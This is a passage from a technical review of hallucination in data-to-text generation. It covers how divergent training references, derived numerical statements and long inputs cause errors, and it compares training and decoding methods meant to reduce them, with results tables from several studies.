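| Random 5% | 9.4 | 52.5 | 26.8 | 98.4% | 62 |
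| Best 5% | 1.8 | 59.3 | 11.8 | 98.9% | 47 |
| Random 10% | 9.6 | 52.7 | 26.8 | 98.6% | 62 |
| Best 10% | 2.0 | 59.6 | 12.5 | 99.2% | 57 |
| All | 9.9 | 52.5 | 31.2 | 98.3% | 82 |

Models trained on the best 5% of examples, about 12,500, scored about 7 PARENT points higher than models trained on the full dataset. The average number of hallucinated items per text fell from about eight to less than one. Training on the random 5% gave no improvement over the full dataset, so the gain came from the choice of examples, not the smaller number. BLEU fell by almost two-thirds, as expected, because it rewards similarity to references that contain so much unsupported material.

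Selection worked much better here than it did for Filippova's recurrent network. This is likely because pre-trained BART could already write sentences and needed few examples to learn the task. But the two experiments also used different datasets and ways of ranking the examples, so comparing them can't confirm that pre-training was the reason.

The random samples fit the arithmetic of the nationality example. With more divergent examples to learn from, BART invented 9.9 items per 100 tokens, up from 8.7 and close to the references' 9.6. The rates do not always match so closely. On WikiBio, 4.2% of the words from Rebuffel and colleagues' standard model were flagged, compared with 24% in the references, and the model's texts were also shorter.

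Liu and colleagues also reduced divergence directly by cutting each training reference to its first sentence, since later sentences in a biography tend to contain more unsupported material. This lowered the rate in the references from 9.6 to 6.0 and the rate in BART's output from 9.9 to 4.3. But BART then covered only 75% of the table's records, down from 98%.

A different approach keeps the whole reference and, during training, adds the items missing from the table to the input, so the model never has to invent them. At test time, the model gets only the table and a plan for ordering its contents. Annotators marked 20.9% of the words as hallucinated in texts from ordinary BART, 15.3% when BART used a plan alone, and 8.1% when training had also included the missing items.

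One of the biographies also offers evidence on whether such inventions come from pre-training. BART wrote that the politician Tom Murray was buried in Oakwood Cemetery in Jackson, Tennessee. The table gives no burial place, and Murray was actually buried in Hollywood Cemetery. Liu and colleagues conclude that BART had learned from the references to mention a burial, and was not reproducing a fact about Murray from pre-training. That is plausible, since biographies often end with a burial, but a single example cannot rule out that BART reproduced pre-training data inaccurately.

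### Errors without divergent references

Models trained on ToTTo's clean references still invent facts too often for divergence to be the only cause. Raters judged 500 outputs from each of two models that started from BERT, and called an output faithful only if the table or a reference supported everything in it.

| Text | All | Familiar kinds of table | New kinds of table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 93.6% | 96.5% | 91.4% |
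| BERT pre-trained on books | 76.2% | 78.7% | 74.2% |
| BERT pre-trained on books and Wikipedia | 73.6% | 81.1% | 66.6% |

Divergence that the annotators missed can explain at most a small part of this gap. One output reversed the result of a 1939 rugby match and called the match the first Currie Cup, which the table did not support. The ratings do not separate additions like "first" from errors like the wrong winner, so they do not measure how much invention remained after cleaning.

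The second model was pre-trained on Wikipedia, which contains the original sentences that the annotators had revised. That might explain why the model was less faithful on new kinds of table, but it was slightly more faithful on familiar ones. Pre-training could teach a model to add a nationality anyway, because biographies usually state one, with or without an accompanying table.

This could also affect models that are prompted without any training on task-specific references. Song and colleagues found that 32-billion-parameter models without fine-tuning hallucinated more often than the best 1.7-billion-parameter models, which were trained on texts written by a larger model. A fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model hallucinated about as often as the small ones. The large models still made fewer incorrect statements than the small ones, with 0.14 to 0.50 per text compared with 1.13. Good training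 examples can therefore reduce a small model's unsupported additions without making it as good as a large model at reading its input.

*Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation* (2024) reports lower scores for T5, BLOOM and Llama 2 on test examples whose references diverge more from the data. These results don't show the effect of divergent training texts, because the paper sorted its test examples by divergence, not its training data. A divergent reference lowers BLEU even for a faithful text, and inputs that led people to write divergent references may also be harder to describe.

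More recent work has looked at a related problem, fine-tuning models on facts they do not already know. In a 2024 experiment, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found that this can make models more likely to hallucinate. *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, cites the experiment and lists noisy training data among the causes of hallucination. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) also cites it, along with evidence that models fine-tuned on well-known facts are more accurate than those fine-tuned on obscure ones.

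If that carries over to data-to-text generation, the harm from a divergent reference depends on the model as well as the table. A model that already encodes the fact that Kian Emadi is British could learn to add facts it has stored, while one that does not would learn to guess.

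## Numbers, comparisons and long inputs

Many sentences about a table state something that no single cell contains. A model has to compare every player's total to write that one had "the most" rebounds, subtract one cell from another to write that the temperature "rose by 3 °C", and count the cloudy entries to write "mostly cloudy". It can get these statements wrong even if it copies values perfectly and invents nothing else.

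Here is an example for the Herons table:

> Okoro led the Herons in both points and rebounds with 24 and 7, ahead of Brandt's 15 and 11.

All four numbers are right, and each belongs to the right player. But Brandt had more rebounds, so the sentence is false. The relation-generation score would still be perfect, because the table contains all four records.

### What a derived statement depends on

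Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, give exact conditions for some of these words. Let *R* be the rows that a sentence is about and *S* the rows that have the property it mentions. Then

$$\text{all: } R \subseteq S, \qquad \text{no: } R \cap S = \emptyset, \qquad \text{most: } |R \cap S| > \tfrac{1}{2}|R|$$

If a table lists 15 patients and a model has an independent 1% chance of misreading each row, it reads all 15 rows correctly 86% of the time. Whether a misreading matters depends on the data. If 12 of the patients smoke, the model can overlook four of them and still correctly write that most patients smoke. If eight smoke, overlooking one would lead it to write that most do not.

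A model that answers directly has to work out the count before it writes "most", while a reasoning model can first list the values and count them.

### Open models on new data in 2024

Kasner and Dusek's QUINTD-1 experiment used tasks ranging from near-copying to heavy summarising. They gave 500 test inputs, 100 from each domain, to Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr, each with 7 billion parameters. Crowdworkers checked every text and found at least one error in 76% (Zephyr) to 86% (Llama 2) of them. GPT-4, given the same job, found errors in 89% to 94%. The crowdworkers found errors in 61% of the texts written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

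The table below shows the crowdworkers' counts, averaged over the three open models. The input lengths come from Song and colleagues, who later used the same benchmark with a newer tokeniser.

| Task | Input tokens | Text tokens | Wrong facts per text | Uncheckable facts per text | Wrong facts per 100 text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | 3,294 | 164 | 4.71 | 1.90 | 2.9 |
| Health chart caption | 3,742 | 79 | 1.80 | 0.49 | 2.3 |
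| Ice hockey report | 335 | 80 | 1.28 | 0.84 | 1.6 |
| Phone description | 1,280 | 126 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.4 |
| Entity description | 122 | 46 | 0.11 | 1.01 | 0.2 |

Input length alone cannot explain the errors. The phone inputs are almost four times as long as the hockey inputs, but the phone descriptions had only a quarter as many wrong facts per token. A phone description can take "5-inch display" from a single cell, but naming the winner in a hockey report requires comparing two scores, and a chart caption has to describe a trend over many years.

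Llama 2 and Mistral both misreported a game that Kristall Saratov lost 1–5 at home to HC Norilsk. Llama 2 gave the score correctly but wrote that Saratov had won and had led throughout. Mistral wrote that the home team won 1–0 and later that Norilsk won 3–1.

In a forecast for the German town of Niemegk, Zephyr gave 9.55 °C as a day's low, although it was one of that day's readings and not the lowest. A crowdworker marked the word "low" as the error, while GPT-4 marked the temperature. Changing either one would correct the sentence.

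The entity descriptions, by contrast, had few wrong facts but about one uncheckable fact each. The models tended to add information because they had so little input to describe. For example, when given a few facts about the company Driven Brands, Llama 2 added a founding year, a headquarters and a list of its brands.

Some raw inputs were 10,000 to 20,000 tokens long, partly because these models encode each digit as a separate token. Kasner and Dusek thinned out the weather and chart data to about 8,000 tokens at most, which still left no room for a worked example in the prompt. When they included only an example's text, without its data, the models copied names from it into their own outputs. The models also guessed units that the data left out, such as whether a wind speed was in km/h or m/s, so a correctly copied number could still give the wrong speed.

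These results don't isolate the effect of length, because the two tasks with the longest inputs also require the most summarising, and Kasner and Dusek did not vary the number of rows within a task.

### The same benchmark with newer models

Song and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with GPT-4.1 and with Qwen3 models of several sizes. They also fine-tuned the Qwen3 models on about 40,000 WebNLG examples, in which a text expresses a few simple triples. GPT-5.1 counted the errors per text:

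| System | Entities | Hockey | Weather | Phones | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 1.05 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 2.53 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 0.09 | 0.02 | 1.86 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.74 | 1.38 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 2.11 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 0.37 | 1.49 | 16.66 | 2.16 | 2.61 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, distilled | 0.10 | 0.03 | 4.47 | 0.87 | 0.36 |

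These counts are not strictly comparable with the 2024 ones because a different judge made them, but the change of judge does not easily explain such a large improvement on weather. GPT-3.5 averaged 2.57 errors per forecast according to the crowdworkers and 5.02 according to GPT-4, while GPT-4.1 averaged 0.76.

GPT-4.1 did worst on phone descriptions, which need little calculation. Most of its errors across the benchmark were claims that could not be checked, rather than wrong ones, and such claims are easy to add to phone descriptions. In the 2024 experiment, for example, GPT-3.5 said one phone had a "sleek and compact design".

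GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced it. Song and colleagues used GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only as judges, so their results don't show how many errors those two models, or the stronger models of late 2026, would make when writing a forecast.

Fine-tuning on simple triples helped the 32-billion-parameter model in every domain except phones. For the smallest model, it raised weather errors from 6.10 to 16.66 per text. Much of this increase came from longer texts. The average forecast grew from 126 tokens to 767, and errors per 100 tokens fell from 4.8 to 2.2. The errors counted by Gemini 2.5 Pro rose less, from 7.19 to 10.83 per text. Human annotators, who checked only 12 inputs, found no increase (3.89 errors per text before and 3.42 after).

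The small model probably learned the wrong task from WebNLG, whose texts express every triple in the input. This is reasonable for seven triples but not for thousands of tokens of weather readings. The 8-billion-parameter model had the same problem to a lesser degree. Its forecasts grew from 121 to 292 tokens, and its errors rose from 3.37 to 5.21. The largest model's forecasts also grew, from 127 to 213 tokens, but with fewer errors.

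### Training a small model on a large model's texts

The last row of the table comes from knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher". Song and colleagues had no human-written texts for these five tasks, so they made their own training data:

1. They took 100 development inputs from each domain, separate from the test inputs.
2. They made simpler versions by keeping only parts of each input. A hockey record has eight blocks of data, which gives 2⁸ − 1 = 255 possible selections, or 25,500 for the whole set.
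3. They made further versions by changing some values or exchanging them between inputs.
4. A 32-billion-parameter teacher, here the one fine-tuned on WebNLG, wrote the texts.
5. The 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on the resulting pairs of input and text.

The student learns only from the teacher's words, not from its probabilities.

The simplified inputs help because they provide far more examples and are easier for the teacher to describe correctly. Replacing the simplified and altered inputs with more real ones (500 per domain instead of 100) gave a worse overall result. On weather, however, GPT-5.1 found 2.79 errors per text with the 500 real inputs, fewer than the 4.47 in the table. A student trained only on partial inputs, without changed values, did better still (2.01). Gemini 2.5 Pro found a much smaller difference between that student and the one in the table (4.33 and 4.65),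 so the advantage of leaving out the changed values is uncertain.

The distilled model made fewer uncheckable claims than the large models but more incorrect statements. Averaged over the five domains, it made 0.05 uncheckable claims per text, compared with 0.35 for Qwen3-32B without fine-tuning and 0.47 for GPT-4.1. It averaged 0.90 incorrect statements per text in the paper's detailed results and 1.13 in the discussion, both well above the large models' rates. More than three-quarters of all its errors were in the forecasts.

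This is probably because not adding a founding year is a matter of style, which a small model can learn from a teacher that rarely adds anything, while finding and combining the right readings in a long table is harder to learn from examples.

One printed forecast, for Goulding in Florida, fits this explanation. It adds no background or praise, but it gets the weather wrong. The student gave 4 January a temperature of 7.46 °C with overcast clouds, which matches the reading for the evening of 3 January. For 7 January, it forecast 17.19 °C with heavy rain, but the input's four readings for that day are between 10.37 °C and 16.6 °C, all overcast with no rain.

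The student also avoids errors by making easier statements. Its caption for a chart of vaccinations in Thailand reports that the share of people vaccinated rose from 0.0 to 79.51 per hundred between the first and last dates, which requires two cells and one comparison. The caption does not identify when the increase was fastest, which would have required many more of both.

A model could make fewer errors by leaving out most of the content, so Song and colleagues had their two judges rate each text's coverage from 1 to 5. Full coverage meant including every fact in entity descriptions, but only the important points in the other tasks. The distilled models covered more than the other 1.7-billion-parameter models and nearly as much as the large teachers, so they did not cut errors simply by omitting more.

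But the teacher sets a low standard on some tasks. GPT-5.1 gave the fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model a coverage score of 4.61 on entities but only 2.76 on weather forecasts, where a 3 means several key omissions. The judges also often disagreed about individual forecasts (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37).

Error counts need to be checked against coverage, as a separate test shows. When Song and colleagues fine-tuned the large model on E2E's short restaurant descriptions instead of WebNLG, it made no errors in its hockey reports, but its coverage score for them was 2.56, compared with 3.99 after training on WebNLG.

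The three expert annotators found fewer errors in the student's texts than in the teacher's for hockey, phones and charts, but more for entities (0.56 against 0.44) and many more for weather (1.67 against 0.78). With 12 inputs per domain, only the weather result is very informative, and it matches the judges' findings.

### Every word in the table, half the statements false

Eida and colleagues tested derived statements on their own, without the rest of a report. GPT-5.5 generated 100 tables, each with 15 rows and 5 to 10 columns, on topics including health, household finance and sport. Four open models then wrote 20 statements about each table, using words such as "all", "some", "no" and "most".

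Each model also wrote a short Python program to check each of its statements. It had the column headings at this stage but not the values, so it had to write a general test. Running the program on the table then gave a verdict on the statement. People also checked each model's statements for 30 tables, about 600 statements per model.

| Model | Refers only to things in the table | True, by program | True, by people (sample) |
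|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 48.7% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.9% | 71.3% | 75.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 96.0% | 87.3% | 92.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.5% | 93.8% | 96.5% |

Almost half of the smallest Llama's statements were false, but a check for invented names or categories would have caught none of these errors, because the output contained nothing from outside the table.

The programs were stricter than people, rejecting a statement that people judged true in 172 of the 211 disagreements. Some programs treated "most" as "all" and rejected a statement because of a single exception. Because each model wrote its own programs, the weakest model also had the least reliable checks, and people agreed with only 80% of its programs' results.

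Even at the best reported accuracy, longer texts would still often contain errors. If each statement has a 96.5% chance of being true and errors are independent, a text that makes 20 statements about a table has only a 49% chance of being entirely correct.

The percentages are not strictly comparable across models. Each model chose its own statements, and gpt-oss-20b relied heavily on "all", so its statements may have been easier. Its figures also cover only 78 of the 100 tables, because tables were excluded when a model failed to produce statements or a working program. The two gpt-oss models reason before answering and the Llama models do not, but they also differ in many other ways, so the experiment does not show how much reasoning helped. The results also do not separate financial or medical tables from the rest.

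Model size appears to matter less for short inputs that need no calculation. Mahapatra and Garain (2024), in *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned twelve older models on five datasets of this kind. On WebNLG, the larger BART scored 0.42 on an entailment-based measure and the smaller one 0.29, but Llama 2 scored 0.57 with both 7 and 13 billion parameters. In the human check of Eida and colleagues' derived statements, the larger Llama 3.1 beat the smaller one by 19 points, although the difference in size was also much greater.

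### Models that choose easier statements

In FreshTab, Onderková and colleagues asked six open models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, to write statements about Wikipedia tables from February to May 2025. They either assigned an operation at random, such as a count, a comparison or a superlative, or let the models choose.

Most of the models tended to write simple statements, Gemma 3 most of all, which helped its scores. This tendency probably also explains why people found fewer errors in statements about the new tables than in statements about older benchmark tables with the same mix of topics. Onderková and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the choice of statement. On the old tables, models wrote statements like "3 episodes have ratings above 16%", perhaps following patterns from their training data, while on the new ones they more often wrote statements like "France is in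 qualifying group D." A model's error rate can therefore fall because it makes simpler statements, even if it is no better at counting.

The remaining errors often came from misunderstanding what the table covered, which can make a statement nonsensical even when its figures are correct. One statement was that the film *Bird* had won the most awards at the Sudbury film festival, but the table listed only the awards for *Bird*. Another was that Myanmar had the second-highest number of people missing after an earthquake, but also that this number equalled the total for all the countries affected.

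The models also made more errors on a set divided equally between sport, politics, culture and other subjects than on one dominated by sport. On the equally divided set, the two reasoning models gave no valid answer in 5% to 10% of cases because their reasoning reached a dead end.

Statements that are harder to derive are also harder to check. Onderková and Dušek note in *Checking for Implicit Assumptions in Data-to-text Generation* that automatic measures and LLM judges are less reliable for inferences. Published error rates for derived statements are therefore less certain than those for names and dates.

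### How serious an expert finds the errors

In all of these counts, a small slip and a dangerous falsehood each score as one error. González-Corbelle, Alonso-Moral and colleagues (2022), in *Dealing with hallucination and omission in neural Natural Language Generation*, asked a meteorologist to grade errors by severity, using forecasts for Galicia, in north-western Spain. Each input table has 96 values, which give the state of the sky in 32 zones for the morning, afternoon and night. Forecasters have to summarise these values, because their own texts average only 186 characters.

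The system was a small Transformer that took half an hour to train, so its error rate is weak evidence about current models. A program compared the weather terms in 272 generated forecasts with the tables and found 46 hallucinations. Of these, 35 mentioned weather that was not in the table, and 11 put weather from the table in the wrong area. The meteorologist considered 12 of the 46 acceptable and the other 34 partly or wholly unacceptable.

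One of the acceptable cases was a forecast of showers "accompanied by hail". The table did not mention hail, so the phrase is an extrinsic hallucination by the definition used here, but the meteorologist pointed out that hail is always possible somewhere when it is raining across the whole region. A statement without support in the data does not necessarily mislead readers, and judging whether it would takes knowledge of the subject.

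Omissions were far more common, and 160 of the 272 texts had at least one, but they were often harmless. The program checked whether each text named every kind of weather in the table, so it counted an omission when a text described "high clouds" as mostly open skies. The meteorologist accepted that wording, and sometimes preferred a text with omissions to one that listed everything. This is one expert's view, and a doctor might be much less tolerant of missing values in a patient report.

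The hail forecast also contains a derived claim, that the showers will be "more frequent in the morning". This looks doubtful too, because the rows that González-Corbelle and colleagues print show weak showers in the morning and stronger ones in the afternoon. The program could not assess this claim because it checked kinds of weather and places but not times of day, so it flagged only the hail.

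## Why fluent text can be inaccurate, and decoding methods that address it

A language model can predict the next word from the input, from the words it has already written, or from both. In "Okoro scored 24 points", the word "points" is easy to predict from "scored 24", but the number has to come from the table. A model that doesn't use the table can still write a plausible score, and the sentence will read just as well. Because accuracy depends mainly on the few words that carry facts, a text can be inaccurate even when all its words fit together well.

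*Sticking to the Facts* (Tian, Narayan et al., 2019) gives an example from WikiBio. Frank Lino was a member of the Bonanno crime family, but the table gave no occupation and mentioned only an FBI surveillance photo. A pointer-generator model generated the description "an American criminal defense attorney". "Attorney" is very likely to follow "criminal defense", and a reader can't tell from the sentence alone that the table doesn't support it.

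In another test, Tian and colleagues erased the encoded table at random steps during generation. Erasing it at about one step in ten changed more than 65% of the texts, but most changes were subtle and the texts hardly looked any worse.

Text that sounds better can contain more errors. Chen and colleagues' raters found GPT-2's biographies slightly more natural without the copy penalty, but those versions contained more unsupported facts. *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation* concludes that larger models in a family write more readable text but may be less faithful. However, it measured readability by overlap with reference texts, which is weak evidence of fluency.

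### Confident decoding

Decoding is the step that turns a model's probabilities into text. Tian and colleagues give each word $y_t$ a confidence score, which is high if the model drew on the table to write the word or if the word needs no support from the table:

$$C_t = A_t + (1-A_t)\,P_B(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

$P_B$ is the probability that a separate language model, which does not see the table, gives to the word. The attention score $A_t$ measures how much the prediction depends on the table. To calculate it, Tian and colleagues changed the network so that one vector, $h_t$, holds only information about the preceding words and another, $a_t$, holds what attention brings in from the table. The network predicts the next word from their sum, $v_t = a_t + h_t$, and the score compares the lengths of the three vectors:

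$$A_t = \frac{|a_t|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|a_t| + |h_t| + |v_t|\right)}$$

Suppose that for "attorney" the table vector has length 5, the text vector has length 12 and the two are at right angles. Their sum has length 13, so $A_t = 5/15 = 0.33$. If the separate language model gives "attorney" a probability of 0.05, the confidence score is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.05 = 0.37. The next table compares "attorney" with two other words from the same sentence. The values are invented, but the attention scores fall in the ranges that Tian and colleagues observed: 0.6 to 0.9 for words supported by the source table, and 0.2 to 0.5 for hallucinated words and standard phrases.

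| Word | Attention score | Language model | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| born | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Brooklyn | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| attorney | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.37 |

An ordinary language model would be a poor choice for $P_B$. If the only Walter in the training texts were a pilot, it could learn that Walters are pilots and then give the word "pilot" a high probability without support from the table. Tian and colleagues therefore partly hide words with high attention scores from $P_B$, so that it learns mostly standard phrasing.

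The method uses the score in three ways:

1. During training, it keeps each word of the reference text with probability $C_t^{\rho}/(C_t^{\rho}+\gamma)$ and trains the generator only on the words it keeps. On WikiBio, ρ settled at about 3.4. With the scores above, the odds of keeping "born" would be about 24 times the odds of keeping "attorney".
2. During writing, it multiplies each word's probability by $C_t^{\kappa}$, with κ at about 0.65. This roughly halves the weight of "attorney" and hardly changes that of "born".
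3. In some versions, a blank replaces any word whose confidence is below a threshold. The model continues from the blank, and the software deletes it from the finished text.

People then judged 500 WikiBio outputs from each system. They called a text faithful if the table or the reference supported everything in it, which is more lenient than checking against the table alone.

| System | Faithful | Fully fluent | Table cells covered | Average length |
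|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT reads and writes | 75.0% | 97.6% | 40.6% | 21.0 |
| Pointer-generator | 79.6% | 93.6% | 39.4% | 19.1 |
| Pointer-generator, confident decoding | 86.8% | 94.6% | 37.8% | 17.0 |
| BERT reads, recurrent network writes | 75.6% | 95.2% | 38.4% | 20.1 |
| Confident decoding, threshold 0.5 | 79.4% | 97.0% | 38.7% | 19.3 |
| Confident decoding, threshold 0.8 | 84.8% | 89.6% | 38.7% | 18.7 |
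| The same, with a preference for longer texts | 80.8% | 85.4% | 40.2% | 21.4 |

The most fluent system was one of the least faithful. Confident decoding made the pointer-generator clearly more faithful without making it less fluent, but its texts became shorter and covered slightly less of the table. In the other group of systems, a threshold of 0.5 improved both faithfulness and fluency by amounts that chance could explain. A threshold of 0.8 improved faithfulness more but left some sentences unfinished, such as one in a version of Lino's biography that ended with "is a former American".

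The words that confident decoding leaves out are not always the wrong ones. Constant Vanden Stock was president of a Belgian football club, but the table listed neither his nationality nor his occupation, and the pointer-generator called him an American figure skater. With confident decoding, the output stopped at "was a", while the version with a threshold of 0.8 stopped at "was an American", which is still false. The confidence score also measures only how much the model attends to the table, so a number from another player's row could score high.

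Part of the gain didn't depend on the attention score. When Tian and colleagues replaced the confidence score with the model's probability for each word, PARENT precision was 78.8, compared with 79.5 for the full method and 77.6 for the ordinary pointer-generator.

### Uncertainty-aware beam search

Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, rely entirely on the model's own probabilities. They measure uncertainty about the next word by entropy, which is zero when one word has all the probability and highest when all words are equally likely:

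$$H(p) = -\sum_w p(w)\ln p(w)$$

A model can be uncertain for two reasons. Several words may be equally good, as with "scored", "had" and "finished with" before a player's points. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and it doesn't imply an error. Epistemic uncertainty arises because the model has not learned what to write. To separate the two, Xiao and Wang train *M* copies of the model (five in their experiments) and compare their predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ with the average prediction $\bar p$:

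$$u_{\text{al}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m), \qquad u_{\text{ep}} = H(\bar p) - u_{\text{al}}$$

Suppose three copies of the model choose among three words. If every copy gives each word a probability of one third, the aleatoric uncertainty is ln 3, or 1.10, and the epistemic uncertainty is zero. If each copy instead gives 98% to a different word and 1% to each of the others, the average prediction is the same, but the aleatoric uncertainty is only 0.11 and the epistemic uncertainty is 0.99. Here, one copy might give 98% to "attorney" as Lino's occupation while another gives 98% to "actor".

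Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step and extends them all. Xiao and Wang subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each text's score:

$$\text{score}(y) = \ln p(y \mid x) - \lambda\, u(y \mid x)$$

Suppose one text has a log-probability of −4.0 and an uncertainty of 0.3, while a plainer one has −5.5 and 0.1. Ordinary beam search ranks the first text higher. Subtracting λ times the uncertainty, with λ = 10, gives scores of −7.0 and −6.5, so the plainer text ranks higher.

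They tested the method on ToTTo with a recurrent network that had no pre-training, and penalised only epistemic uncertainty. People judged 100 texts for each value of λ.

| λ | BLEU | Fluent | Faithful | Covers less than the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.1 | 92% | 79% | 34% |
| 10 | 33.6 | 83% | 84% | 41% |
| 20 | 27.4 | 73% | 80% | 52% |

The rise from 79 to 84 faithful texts could easily be due to chance, and it almost disappeared at the higher penalty. The loss of fluency and coverage at λ = 20 is too large to be due to chance.

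The printed examples show why the method loses content. Without a penalty, the system correctly named Janet Gaynor as a winner of the best-actress Oscar but added that it was "for his performance in janet gaynor". With λ = 10, it stopped after "best actress", which removed the error but left out the film. For the Olympic sailor Thomas Barrows, λ = 20 removed the correct facts that the score of 164 came from the 2008 Olympics and that Barrows represented the Virgin Islands.

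Xiao and Wang also tried the method on image captions. The strongest penalty on epistemic uncertainty lowered the share of mentioned objects that were not in the picture from 5.5% to 3.6%, but the captions mentioned 11% fewer objects. That is about four correct mentions lost for every wrong one removed. Penalising aleatoric uncertainty could be worse. At the highest setting, 28.4% of the captions were generic, such as "there is no image here to provide a caption for".

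The penalty also cannot prevent an error that all five copies agree on, such as adding a wrong nationality, which they all learned to do from the same reference texts.

### Comparing predictions with and without the input

With a pre-trained model, one can measure directly how much the input contributes by running the model twice. *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023) introduced context-aware decoding, which compares the scores (logits) that a word gets with and without the input and favours words that the input makes more likely:

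$$\text{new logit} = (1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}_{\text{with input}} - \alpha\,\text{logit}_{\text{without input}}$$

Suppose the input gives Milan as Italy's capital, but the model's logit for "Rome" exceeds its logit for "Milan" by 0.5 with the input and by 3 without it. If these are the only two candidates, "Milan" has a probability of 38%. With α = 0.9, a setting used in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025), the lead of "Rome" becomes 1.9 × 0.5 − 0.9 × 3 = −1.75, and the probability of "Milan" rises to 85%. Running the model a second time without the input doubles the computation.

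The same subtraction can damage ordinary wording. If "a" is ahead of "the" by 2 with the input and by 5 without it, the new difference is −0.7 and the model writes "the". *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) warns that too much contrast disrupts the text when the input and the model's memory already agree. Most data-to-text inputs are true, so they should often agree with the model's memory.

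*Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead raises the logits of words that the input supports. This made summaries and answers to questions more faithful with little extra computation. On the Herons table, though, a simple boost of this kind would raise the logit of "Brandt" as well as that of "Okoro", because both names are in the input.

A trained checker, or critic, can in principle tell the two apart. Lango and Dušek (2023), in *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation*, trained a classifier to estimate whether an unfinished text matches its data. Its positive examples were the openings of reference texts, and its negative examples were openings that ended in a wrong word. At each step, it checks the five most probable next words and adjusts their scores:

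$$\ln p(\text{word} \mid \text{text so far}, x) + \lambda \ln p(\text{match} \mid \text{text so far and word}, x)$$

With λ = 0.25, a word with a probability of 0.6 and a match score of 0.05 ranks slightly below a word with a probability of 0.3 and a match score of 0.95.

Five experts marked the outputs of a fine-tuned BART for 100 WebNLG inputs. The table gives the percentage of texts with each fault.

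| Decoding | Major hallucinations | Omissions | Poor grammar or hard to read | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40 | 25 | 20 | 8 |
| Critic trained on single wrong words | 30 | 20 | 17 | 4 |
| Critic trained on wrong sentences too | 29 | 27 | 11 | 8 |

The first critic reduced all four faults, though the sample was small. On the whole test set, the second critic also raised an entailment score from 0.841 to 0.868, a statistically significant increase.

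These gains did not carry over to larger models. In *SCOPE*, Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral on four datasets, including FeTaQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables. They then tried context-aware decoding, the critic and PMI decoding, which uses the contrast only where the model is uncertain. The table gives entailment scores out of 100 for the smaller Llama 2, with their own training method in the last row.

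| Method | ToTTo | E2E | FeTaQA | WebNLG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.4 | 92.6 | 39.1 | 79.4 |
| Context-aware decoding | 46.3 | 92.7 | 39.7 | 79.6 |
| PMI decoding | 46.4 | 92.7 | 39.2 | 79.5 |
| Critic | 46.2 | 92.7 | 39.1 | 79.5 |
| SCOPE | 51.9 | 94.6 | 43.0 | 83.4 |

GPT-4 compared ToTTo texts from context-aware decoding with those from ordinary decoding and rated 93% of the pairs equally faithful. Duong and colleagues suspect that the older methods suit smaller models or summarisation better.

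SCOPE changes the training rather than the decoding. It fine-tunes a model on half of the data, then writes a deliberately bad text for each input in the other half. At each step, it draws the next token either from the fine-tuned model or, with a probability of about one half, from the original model, which cannot see the input. The result is fluent but contains invented and contradictory facts. In the second stage, the model learns to prefer the reference *y* to the bad text *y*⁻:

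$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{p(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $p_0$ is the model after the first stage, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly training enforces the preference. Five people compared 125 pairs of ToTTo descriptions. They judged SCOPE's description more faithful in 40% of cases and the one from ordinary fine-tuning more faithful in 15%, with the rest tied.

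The bad examples need to differ enough from the references. When SCOPE drew too few tokens from the model that does not see the input, the bad examples closely resembled the references. Training then lowered the probability of both, and the model being trained began to repeat itself.

### When BLEU rises and entailment falls

Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, tested diffusion language models. A model of this kind, such as LLaDA, starts with a row of masked positions and fills them in over many steps, so it can use words on both sides of a gap.

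They gave LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model, 500 ToTTo inputs with zero to ten worked examples in the prompt, choosing the examples whose tables were most similar to the input table. They also fine-tuned a copy on 5,000 ToTTo examples.

| Examples in prompt | LLaDA, BLEU | LLaDA, entailment | Fine-tuned, BLEU | Fine-tuned, entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3 | 0.78 | 12.1 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 21.5 | 0.62 | 24.2 | 0.36 |
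| 3 | 21.8 | 0.62 | 23.3 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 22.0 | 0.52 | 23.9 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 20.7 | 0.57 | 22.0 | 0.55 |

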